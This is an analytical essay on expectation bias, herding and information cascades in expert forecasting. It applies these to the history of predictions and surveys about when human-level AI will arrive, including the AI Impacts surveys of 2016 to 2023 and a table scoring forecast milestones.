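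Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas may have been influenced by their expectations when they measured the electron's g-factor, a number that relates its magnetism to its rotation, in 1915. They expected 1 and got 1.02 ± 0.10, but the correct value is about 2. The American physicist Barnett had independently got 2.0 and 2.3, according to Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*. After hearing of their result, Barnett repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4, adding that 1.0 was within his error. The historian Peter Galison speculates that Einstein and de Haas corrected the faults that raised g and left alone those that lowered it. Barnett's revision is better evidence of herding than the measurements of the electron's charge, because his results moved toward someone else's after he learned of them.

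Arithmetic mistakes can go uncorrected in the same way. When Nichols and Hull first measured the pressure of light, they reported agreement with theory to within 1%. Other physicists later found several mistakes in their calculations, and correcting these widened the gap to 10%. Jeng thinks the pair would have checked more carefully if the mistakes had made the agreement worse. He also cites a review of 21 psychology studies, in which about two-thirds of observers' recording errors favoured their own hypothesis.

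Experimenters can also discard readings that look wrong. Millikan wrote that he had reported every drop from 60 consecutive days, but his notebooks show that he left some out, a few because their charges were too far from what he expected. Ashworth, in *Robert Millikan*, argues that Millikan had good reason to drop uncertain measurements and that restoring them would make little difference to his value for the electron's charge.

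The historian of physics Allan Franklin calls such shifts and trends *bandwagon effects*. His most dramatic example is the parameter for the asymmetry between matter and antimatter, whose measured values shifted in 1973. In 1974, Feynman told his audience that physicists no longer had this habit. Bailey's *Not Normal* found a more general sign of the effect in physics, where measurements agree more closely if they were published at around the same time. Measurements in medicine show no such pattern.

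Agreement between results from the same period can have other causes, since experimenters often use the same methods and the same values for other constants. If results cluster for years and then jump, physicists may have stopped herding, or someone may have built a better apparatus. Results are more suspicious when they lie closer to an expected value than their error bars allow. Henrion and Fischhoff found this in laboratories' comparisons of the US standard for electrical resistance with its theoretical definition. The ratio should be 1 if the calibrations are correct, and the results had only a 1 in 200 chance of clustering as tightly around 1 as they did.

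Extra checking of surprising results catches mistakes. Bailey notes that early claims of very strong evidence for faster-than-light neutrinos and for cosmic inflation did not survive to publication. But the bias arises when experimenters check surprising results more carefully than expected ones.

### Blind analysis

In a blind analysis, the experimenters add a secret random number to their raw data. They reveal the number and subtract it only after they have looked for faults and completed all the calculations. Until then they can't tell whether their result is close to the accepted value, so they have no reason to stop searching early.

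William Fairbank's group tried blind analysis after apparently discovering free quarks, particles with a third of the electron's charge. The group had measured the charges on small niobium spheres as −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328 times e, very close to the predicted thirds. Other experimenters found no free quarks, and some physicists suggested that the group's calculations were complicated enough for its expectations to have influenced the results. The blind analysis gave charges of +0.189 and +0.253, each with a stated error of 0.02. These values fit neither the quark model nor any other major theory.

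Blind analysis does not correct an error in a value that everyone uses. If Millikan had worked blind, he would still have used the same incorrect viscosity of air and got the same charge for the electron.

### Information cascades

People can also herd for rational reasons. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a model of *information cascades*, in which rational people end up ignoring their own evidence. In a simple version, people choose in turn between two options, one right and one wrong. Each person has a private clue that points to the right option two times in three, and sees the earlier choices but not the clues behind them. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

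The first person follows the clue. The second person makes the same choice if the second clue agrees with it, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. The possible results are:

- both right: (2/3 × 2/3) + (2/3 × 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9
- both wrong: (1/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9
- one right and one wrong: the remaining 2/9

If the first two people agree, the third should copy them whatever the third clue says, because two matching choices favour an option by 2.5 to 1 and a single opposing clue counts for only 2 to 1. Everyone knows the third person would have copied regardless, so others learn nothing from that choice, and the fourth person faces the same odds and copies too. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. Eventually a pair agrees, and the chance that it agrees on the wrong option is (2/9)/(5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about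 29%.

A long queue of people does hardly any better than one person acting alone, who would be wrong 33% of the time. If 101 people instead voted independently, each following their own clue, the majority would be wrong in well under 0.1% of cases. The queue does worse with just as many clues because most people in it never act on theirs.

A cascade is easier to overturn than it looks. The odds stay at 2.5 to 1 however many people have joined, so a newcomer whose clue points the other way and is right three times in four would go against everyone before them. The model also exaggerates the problem for AI forecasts, because a forecaster who publishes a date or a probability, perhaps with reasons, reveals much more than someone who only chooses between two options.

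### Experiments on seeing other people's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students sat in separate cubicles, in groups of 12, and estimated each answer five times. They were paid for accuracy. Between rounds, depending on the question, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing.

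When the students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates converged sharply, but the group's error did not fall significantly. (The researchers measured that error with the geometric mean, because a few enormous guesses distort the ordinary mean.) The true answer ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident. Anyone who judged the groups by their agreement and confidence would have mistakenly trusted them more after the exchange.

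The students' first estimates already shared an error, since their geometric mean was too low on all six questions, by 12% to 55%. Moving towards the middle of a group's estimates doesn't help when the middle is wrong. The error fell slightly, though, when students saw the ordinary average, which was usually higher than the geometric mean and so pulled low guesses up.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported a more favourable result in 2017. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes their experiment, which placed people in online networks of 40 and asked them questions such as how many candies were in a jar. Each person made an estimate and then revised it twice after seeing the average of their contacts' estimates. In networks where everyone had the same number of contacts, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, but the error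 of the group's mean fell too, by 10%. Control groups, whose members revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's, showed no such improvement. The mean improved in the networks because accurate people changed their estimates less and so had more influence on it.

In other networks, one randomly chosen person had far more contacts than the rest, and these groups did not reliably become more accurate. The error of the mean fell by 43% when the central person's estimate moved the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it moved the group away. Many people who debate AI timelines in public read the same few prominent forecasts, so the debate probably resembles these networks more than networks in which everyone has the same number of contacts.

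Becker argues that the Zurich study was too small to detect an improvement of the size he found. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), which models the Zurich experiment, concludes that the diversity and accuracy of a group's initial estimates determine whether influence helps. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* reaches a similar conclusion from four sets of experimental data.

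Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, reanalysed six experiments, including these two. They found that individuals usually became more accurate even when their group's average became less accurate. This can happen because, by the diversity prediction theorem, the average individual's squared error equals the group's squared error plus the diversity of its estimates. If discussion raises the group's squared error from 100 to 120 but reduces diversity from 60 to 20, the average individual's squared error falls from 160 to 140. A survey that published only the group's average would still be less accurate after the discussion.

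### Caution in scientific assessments

Herding pulls estimates towards whatever others have said, which may be too high or too low. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer argued that climate scientists also share a bias in a fixed direction, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". They argued that scientists prize restraint and scepticism, and so demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. One of their main examples is the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its projected range for sea-level rise left out possible rapid changes in the flow of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, because the published research gave no good basis for estimating them.

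If the thesis is right, such caution would contribute to the constant b, and an analyst could correct for it. But not every forecast has been too mild. In 1990 the IPCC expected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions kept growing, and the actual rate has been closer to 0.2°C, partly because some emissions grew less than the panel had assumed. The underestimates may also amount to only a few independent errors, since the same warming melts sea ice, glaciers and ice sheets. Scientists also have a reason to exaggerate, because dramatic findings attract attention and funding. And a range published with a note that it omits one process is incomplete rather than biased, although a reader who misses the note will still underestimate the change.

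The argument applies less clearly to AI surveys. Respondents answer individually and don't have to agree on a text, so they have less reason to fear sounding alarmist. It is also unclear which answer AI researchers would consider undramatic, since their field benefits from expectations of rapid progress.

### AI models as a common source

Forecasters who never see one another's estimates can still make the same error if they all consult the same AI models. Spiro found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.78, without the 27% of questions whose answers seemed likely to have been in the training data, so exposure to answers in training does not by itself explain it.

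Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. The test used 179 questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Between the start of that month and February 2023, the site's combined forecasts moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But the forecasts were also moving towards the correct answers, and after adjusting for this, Spiro found no statistically significant influence from the models.

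This is weak evidence that people were unaffected. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Spiro estimated. It also covered the first few months after ChatGPT's launch, before the three models in the study existed, so it can't show how much forecasters rely on AI now.

People may also have influenced the models. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch, people and models made similar errors across five subject areas, with a correlation of 0.87. On the 16 technology questions, for example, both put the probability of "yes" about 25 percentage points too high on average. Spiro suggests that the models learned these errors from human writing. The resemblance disappeared on later questions, but there were only 60 of those, and the change could easily be due to chance.

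Even light use of a common model could matter. If otherwise independent forecasters each give 25% weight to the same model's answer and 75% to equally reliable evidence of their own, their errors have a correlation of 0.1, and a panel of any size amounts to fewer than ten independent forecasters.

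## Predictions and surveys of human-level AI before 2016

For decades, the usual complaint about AI experts was that they expected too much too soon. If so, they had a directional bias, and an analyst could improve their next forecast by adding some years to it. The evidence before 2016 consisted of some famous predictions, a collection of 95 published ones and about a dozen small surveys.

### Early predictions and their outcomes

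In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Conversable Economist's blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints his list of predictions. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline.

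Muehlhauser (2016), who looked up many early forecasts in their original context, quotes several by the mathematician I. J. Good about when a machine would have general intelligence. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means between about 1972 and 1989, if anyone managed it within a century. In 1962 he named 1978, and in 1970 he named 1994, give or take ten years. No such machine appeared by any of these dates. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". Nobody was close to solving it a generation later, in the 1990s.

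Some other famous examples are weaker than they look. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs, including those that depend on face-to-face contact. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald".

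Some researchers were sceptical. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that tasks such as translation might need a different type of computer. At the same meeting John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, responded to Minsky's optimism by asking, "Will I live so long?" Muehlhauser notes that most early publications on AI gave no timeline at all, perhaps because sceptics had less reason to write one down. The optimists also knew one another's opinions. Minsky wrote in 1961 that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his view, so their failed predictions may be one shared error.

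### Michie's poll of 1972

The first known survey on the subject, published in 1973 by the British AI researcher Donald Michie, doesn't fit the account of general optimism. Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence how long it would take to build a computing system with adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 50 years and 42% said more than 50.

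The median answer to Michie's question was 50 years, whereas most later surveys had medians of 30 to 40 years, as Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism*. Grace also notes that 63 people answered the question, while the largest collection of published predictions held only 11 others from before 1980. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) were also cautious, describing machines as "still remote" from human-level thought.

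The poll offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected 35 had to choose 20 or 50, and the true median could have been well under 50. It also didn't ask respondents how confident they were. The respondents may not have been typical, since *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes them as participants in a lecture series at University College London.

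Taken literally, the median answer was 2022. Machines did not have general human-level intelligence by then, so that answer was too early, though so far only slightly. The 42% who chose more than 50 years were right. The poll also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

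### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the first large study of published predictions. It drew on a literature search by two researchers working for the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They had found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

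Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single date. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the stated year if the predictor gave a year with a 50% chance. Some cases required judgment. For example, a prediction of AI within 40 years could mean a range with a midpoint 20 years away, or a deadline 40 years away.

Predicted dates were often 50 years apart, but 34 of the 95 predictions placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala considered this weak evidence for the old joke that AI is always about 20 years away. One explanation is that such a date makes the predictor's work seem important but is too distant to be proved wrong during their current career. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for a rival theory, that people expect AI just before their own deaths, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

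A forecaster could repeat "20 years" every decade without being irrational. Suppose AI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it doesn't arrive within the next 20 years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, however long people have already waited. AI Impacts, the research group that later organised the surveys of AI authors, makes the general point in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* that some reasonable forecasts stay the same as time passes.

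Armstrong and Sotala also reported, based on a misread spreadsheet, that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, with 34% and 39% of them, respectively, in the range of 16 to 25 years. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, for example, a model or an argument. Five people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

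When Armstrong then sorted the predictors by profession, the groups' predictions no longer looked alike. Researchers working directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) put AI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The groups were small, but the result gives no reason to think that experts and outsiders predict alike.

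Armstrong and Sotala also examined the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. These had much the same spread of waiting times as the whole collection, so they suspected that newer predictions had the same faults. AI Impacts objects that a prediction can fail only after its date has passed, which makes short predictions more common among the failures. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By 2012 six of the nine predictions have failed, and three of those six are ten-year predictions, compared with a third of all nine. If the way people made predictions had stayed the same, the failures should have had shorter waiting times than the whole collection. The similarity therefore suggests, if anything, that newer predictions differed from older ones, although 15 failures are too few to settle the matter.

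### Public statements and surveys

AI Impacts edited the same collection to remove duplicates, survey results, entries that weren't about general AI, and repeated predictions by one person within ten years. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the 65 predictions that remained. The six from before 1980 all predicted a shorter wait for AI than the collection's median of 30 years. Six independent predictions would all fall below the median by chance one time in 64, but this would happen more often if the people making them shared their opinions. Predictions from before and after 2000 had similar waiting times.

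Published predictions are a poor sample of what experts believe, because people choose whether to make them. Someone who expects AI soon may be more likely to say so than someone who expects nothing for a century. Between 1971 and 1992, when many researchers had become disillusioned, the collectors found only three published forecasts by individuals. Muehlhauser also found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and a series of interviews by Alexander Kruel. The collection therefore represents far fewer than 65 independent opinions. Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created, so MIRI's researchers were likely to find them.

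Surveys reduce the selection bias in public predictions by asking people who would otherwise have said nothing. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. AI researchers interviewed by Kruel gave a median of 2062, against 2051 for public statements. Participants in a 2009 AGI conference gave 2040, against 2033. For AGI researchers interviewed by Kruel, the survey date was two years earlier than the public statement date. The surveys typically gave dates about one decade later than public statements, and at most two decades later. The comparison is rough, partly because Kruel's interviews are included in both the survey data and the public statement data.

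AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimated that the tendency of optimists to speak publicly moves median dates earlier by less than a decade, and that drawing predictions from an optimistic group moves them by around two decades. People who think AI is close are more likely to make a career of it, which could explain why the median public prediction since 2000 was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers.

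These estimates compare forecasters with one another because the true date is unknown. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, the AGI researchers' median will have been almost exactly right, and the supposedly less biased group's median will have been 16 years too late.

### Four groups, one questionnaire

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups the same questions in 2012 and 2013. They defined HLMI as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, an easier standard than the one Grace and colleagues used later. The table shows results from Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The fourth column gives the median year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of HLMI, and the last gives the mean probability they assigned to its long-run effect being an existential catastrophe.

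| Group | Replies / invited | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 / 88 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 / 111 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 / 250 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 / 100 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 / 549 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

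The median date for all respondents was the same as for the AGI group, and eight to ten years earlier than for any other group. AGI conference participants made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who replied. If the Greek researchers had replied at the same rate as the AGI participants, there would have been about 160 of them. The overall median would then probably have been several years later, and the estimated chance of catastrophe would have been lower, without any new evidence about AI.

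The people who didn't reply may also have had different opinions. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire". To check for this *participation bias*, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to answer. Only three did, which is too few to show whether the survey was biased. Two, from the group of most cited authors, expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the third, from the philosophy conference, expected it 55 years later than that group's median. Seven of the original respondents said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%, and Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the medians.

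Earlier conference polls differed much more. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, participants predicted when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 answers, 41% were "more than 50 years" and 41% were "never". Three years later, the median predictions of 21 people at an AGI conference were 2040 for passing the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, and 2045 for Nobel-quality research. The wording of the questions accounts for some of the difference, but the conferences also attracted very different people.

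Later surveys found similar effects. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed participants at three AI conferences in 2018, and participants at the conference devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates than the others. They also describe a survey by Toby Walsh in which experts were more cautious than readers of an article about a poker-playing program. Two groups of experts gave medians of 2065 and 2061, while the readers gave 2039.

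### Why the known failures were all too early

Until human-level AI arrives, the only forecasts of its date that can be proven wrong are those that were too early. Suppose that it will arrive in 2045, and that forecasts are spread evenly from 2015 to 2075, so that their average is right. By 2030, a quarter of the forecasts will have failed, all because they were too early. An observer who looked only at these failures would conclude that the forecasters were biased towards early dates.

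The record before 2016 had this problem. Only 15 of the 95 predictions Armstrong and Sotala collected had failed by 2012, and the dates by which respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave human-level AI a 50% chance were decades away. Predictions about narrower achievements, such as Simon's about chess, are better evidence because they could prove too early or too late. But the famous ones came from a few enthusiasts in the 1950s and 1960s, so they are weak evidence about the average researcher in 2015.

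There was no good evidence that surveys of ordinary AI researchers were biased toward optimism, though it was reasonable to suspect this bias in people who volunteered predictions. The surveys of published AI researchers that began in 2016 asked about many narrower milestones, and AI reached a number of these earlier than respondents expected. Adding a decade to those forecasts to correct for optimism would have made them less accurate.

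## The surveys of AI authors in 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, asking nearly the same questions each time. It invited everyone in a defined population, or a random sample of them, instead of collecting predictions that people had volunteered. It also asked about dozens of narrow tasks, some of which AI has since done, so some of the forecasts can now be scored.

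### How the surveys work

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe the 2016 survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied (21%). The 2022 survey went to a random half of the authors at the same two conferences and got 738 replies (17%). In 2023 Grace and colleagues added four venues and reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% of recipients replied. They offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes.

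Each question about timing asks for three points on a probability curve. Half of the respondents get a *fixed-probabilities* version, which asks in how many years the chance of some achievement will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get a *fixed-years* version, which asks for the chance that it will happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last figure is 40 years. This was a slip in an earlier survey, and the organisers kept it for consistency.)

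The analysts then fit a gamma curve to each person's three points. This smooth curve has two adjustable parameters, starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. Finally, they average all the curves year by year. If one respondent's curve is at 90% in 2047 and another's is at 10%, the average for that year is 50%, although neither person named a date near 2047. The early part of the average depends mostly on the respondents who expect the fastest progress. If one person in ten were certain of HLMI by 2027 and nobody else gave it any chance, the average would be 10% in 2027.

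Some respondents answered a question about *full automation of labor* (FAOL) instead of HLMI. FAOL is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the years in which the averaged curves reach 10% and 50%.

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
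| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In 2019 a different team ran a similar survey of 296 researchers at the same two conferences, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). The team defined human-level machine intelligence less strictly, as machines that can collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks. The 50% date was 2060, about the same as in 2016 and 2022, even though an easier standard should have produced an earlier date.

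### Thirteen years in fourteen months

The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the 14 months before the 2023 survey. The 13-year shift is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001 for the fixed-probabilities answers). The added venues can't explain it either, because Grace and colleagues found that authors from the two original conferences gave an HLMI date within about three months of the date other authors gave.

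Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and many prominent researchers signed public letters about the dangers of AI. Respondents saw the same events and, on average, revised their forecasts in the same direction. If the 2022 answers had contained only individual error, a new sample would have produced a date close to 2060 again.

The move from 2060 to 2047 puts a lower limit on the shared error, whenever HLMI arrives. The two dates are 13 years apart, so at least one of the two surveys must be wrong by 6.5 years or more, and both could be wrong by much more.

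Forecasters should change their minds when something surprising happens, so a large revision isn't necessarily a sign of bad judgment. In the earlier notation, this revision is evidence of a large s but provides little evidence about b.

The expected wait for FAOL fell from about 142 years to 93, and the wait for HLMI fell from about 37 years to 24. Although the FAOL date moved further, by 48 years, both waits fell by about 35%, as they would if respondents had decided that AI was progressing about 50% faster than they had thought. The two changes could easily reflect a single revision, so they shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence.

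Forecast dates for narrow tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. Most of these tasks were expected in less than ten years, so the same proportional revision would shorten the wait by only a few years. The time between the surveys would account for more than one of those years.

### How much the wording matters

Wording is the only source of shared error that these surveys can measure directly. The organisers randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of each question, so the groups should differ only in the wording they saw. In 2023, the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, while the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance within 17 years. These dates are 17 years apart, so at least one must be wrong by 8.5 years or more.

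*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers, which show the effect before any curve fitting. When the 2023 survey asked for the year in which HLMI would have a 50% chance, the median reply was 20 years away. When it asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median reply was 30%, and the median reached 50% only for the 40-year question. The organisers give both versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. The resulting date, 24 years away, is a compromise between conflicting answers, and their errors may not cancel.

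The pattern is less regular for narrow tasks. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, compared the two versions for ten tasks in the first survey. The fixed-years version gave later dates for five, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger: 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Yet if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupations they could not do. If the two questions describe the same event, at least one of the 2023 dates is wrong by more than 34 years.

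Grace and colleagues don't know what causes this gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate dates for four specific jobs and then think of one that would be among the last to be automated, which may have brought difficult cases to mind. Some may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Some may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite an instruction to consider only feasibility.

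A third method gave a result close to the HLMI date. Respondents estimated what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. At that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. This does little to confirm the HLMI date, because the estimates come from the same people, and one area reaching human level is different from machines doing everything.

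Readers usually hear only the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the FAOL date. People who rely on such articles will share an error that isn't in the survey.

### Fitting curves and averaging them

A gamma curve usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points, and some of the fits are poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski tried flexible curves that match all three points exactly, and also tried other measures of fit, but the averaged forecast hardly changed.

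The method of averaging mattered more. Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean lowers the probabilities in the early years and raises them in later ones, because a few respondents expect AI very soon and a few expect it extremely late.

The mean also depends little on how confident a sceptic is. If two people put the chance of some event at 1% and 10%, the mean is 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the mean falls only to 5.05%. Another method, the geometric mean of the odds, would fall from about 3.2% to 1.0%, but it doesn't work when people answer exactly 0% or 100%, as many did.

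Adamczewski's preferred analysis pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight and takes the median. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The published HLMI curve reaches 50% in 2047, so a defensible reanalysis of the same survey puts the 50% date 26 years later. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, but is moderately confident that pooling the two questions is an improvement.

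These choices show that the average describes few of the respondents, but not whether the respondents are right. For the chance of full automation by 2048, the middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, many respondents gave a probability near zero and many others gave one near 100%.

### Who answered

About 85% of the people invited in 2023 did not take part, so participation bias could be large. To limit it, the organisers described the topic in their invitation only as the future of AI progress, and they offered payment to everyone after a trial in which payment substantially raised the response rate. However, the emails linked to the earlier surveys, so recipients could find out what to expect.

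Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. Researchers working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

Most of these characteristics had no clear relation to the HLMI date. The exception was region, as respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. They made up about 39% of those whose region was known. If the correct share was 46%, as their lower response rate suggests, correcting it would make the overall date less than a year earlier.

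People may also have taken part because they already cared about the subject. But only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts or activists probably did not dominate the sample.

None of these checks can detect a difference of opinion between respondents and non-respondents that is unrelated to job, sex, region or citations. If the non-respondents expected HLMI ten years later than otherwise similar respondents did, the average for everyone invited would be 8.5 years later than the published one. There is no evidence of such a difference, but there is also little evidence that could rule it out.

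### Scoring the narrow tasks

Respondents to the surveys estimate when each task will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but a task that hasn't been demonstrated may also be feasible, since perhaps nobody has tried it.

Levermore judged which of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey AI had done by February 2023. The experts' probabilities implied that AI would have done about nine by then. Levermore counted ten, but gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 because many cases were debatable. The experts were therefore not clearly too optimistic or too pessimistic.

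Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counting 1 for a task done and 0 for one not done. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21 in the corrected version. Multiplying all their predicted waits by 1.5 would have raised this to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 would have raised it to 0.29.

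A score of 0.21 is modest, because someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would be done, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored the same. But Levermore's method rounded many of the experts' probabilities down, which probably made their score worse. Shuffling their forecasts among the tasks at random gave a worse score of 0.31, so the experts had some idea of which tasks would come first.

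Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Their errors were shared within each subject but went in opposite directions between subjects, so they roughly cancelled out in the total.

The table extends the comparison to December 2026 for 12 milestones, including one occupation. Grace and colleagues plot most of the 2022 and 2023 dates on graphs without printing them, but they state that all but six of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey had at least a 50% chance within ten years, which the table shows as "by 2033".

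| Milestone | Condition in the question | 2016 forecast | 2023 forecast | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | Play "well enough to win the World Series of Poker" | 2020 | by 2033 | Probably, 2019 |
| Folding laundry | "as fast as the median human clothing store employee", and as well | 2022 | by 2033 | No clear case |
| StarCraft II, a strategy game | Beat the best players half the time, "given a video of the screen" | 2022 | by 2033 | No clear case |
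| Simple Python programs | "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code" for sorting and similar jobs | 2024 | by 2033 | Yes, 2021 |
| School history essay | "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors" | 2026 | by 2033 | Yes, by 2023 |
| Truck driving | "better and more cheaply than human workers" | 2027 | after 2027 | Not yet |
| Bestselling novel | "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list" | 2049 | by 2033 | No clear case |
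| Putnam mathematics competition | "as well as the best human entrants" | 2050 | by 2033 | Yes, 2025 |
| Publishable theorems | "Routinely and autonomously", including choosing what to prove | 2059 | 2045 | Partly, 2026 |
| Machine learning paper | Good enough for a leading conference, without more human input | Not asked | 2042 | Partly, 2025 |
| Security flaw | Find and patch one in widely used open-source software | Not asked | by 2033 | Yes, 2025 |
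| Long-unsolved mathematics problem | "solve one without more input from humans" | Not asked | 2050 | Very probably, 2026 |

Some of these verdicts are disputable. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 but did not enter the World Series. DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of StarCraft II players that year, which is short of beating the best. OpenAI's Codex could write short Python programs in 2021, but it had probably seen many sorting programs in training, and the question was about a machine working from a specification and a few examples.

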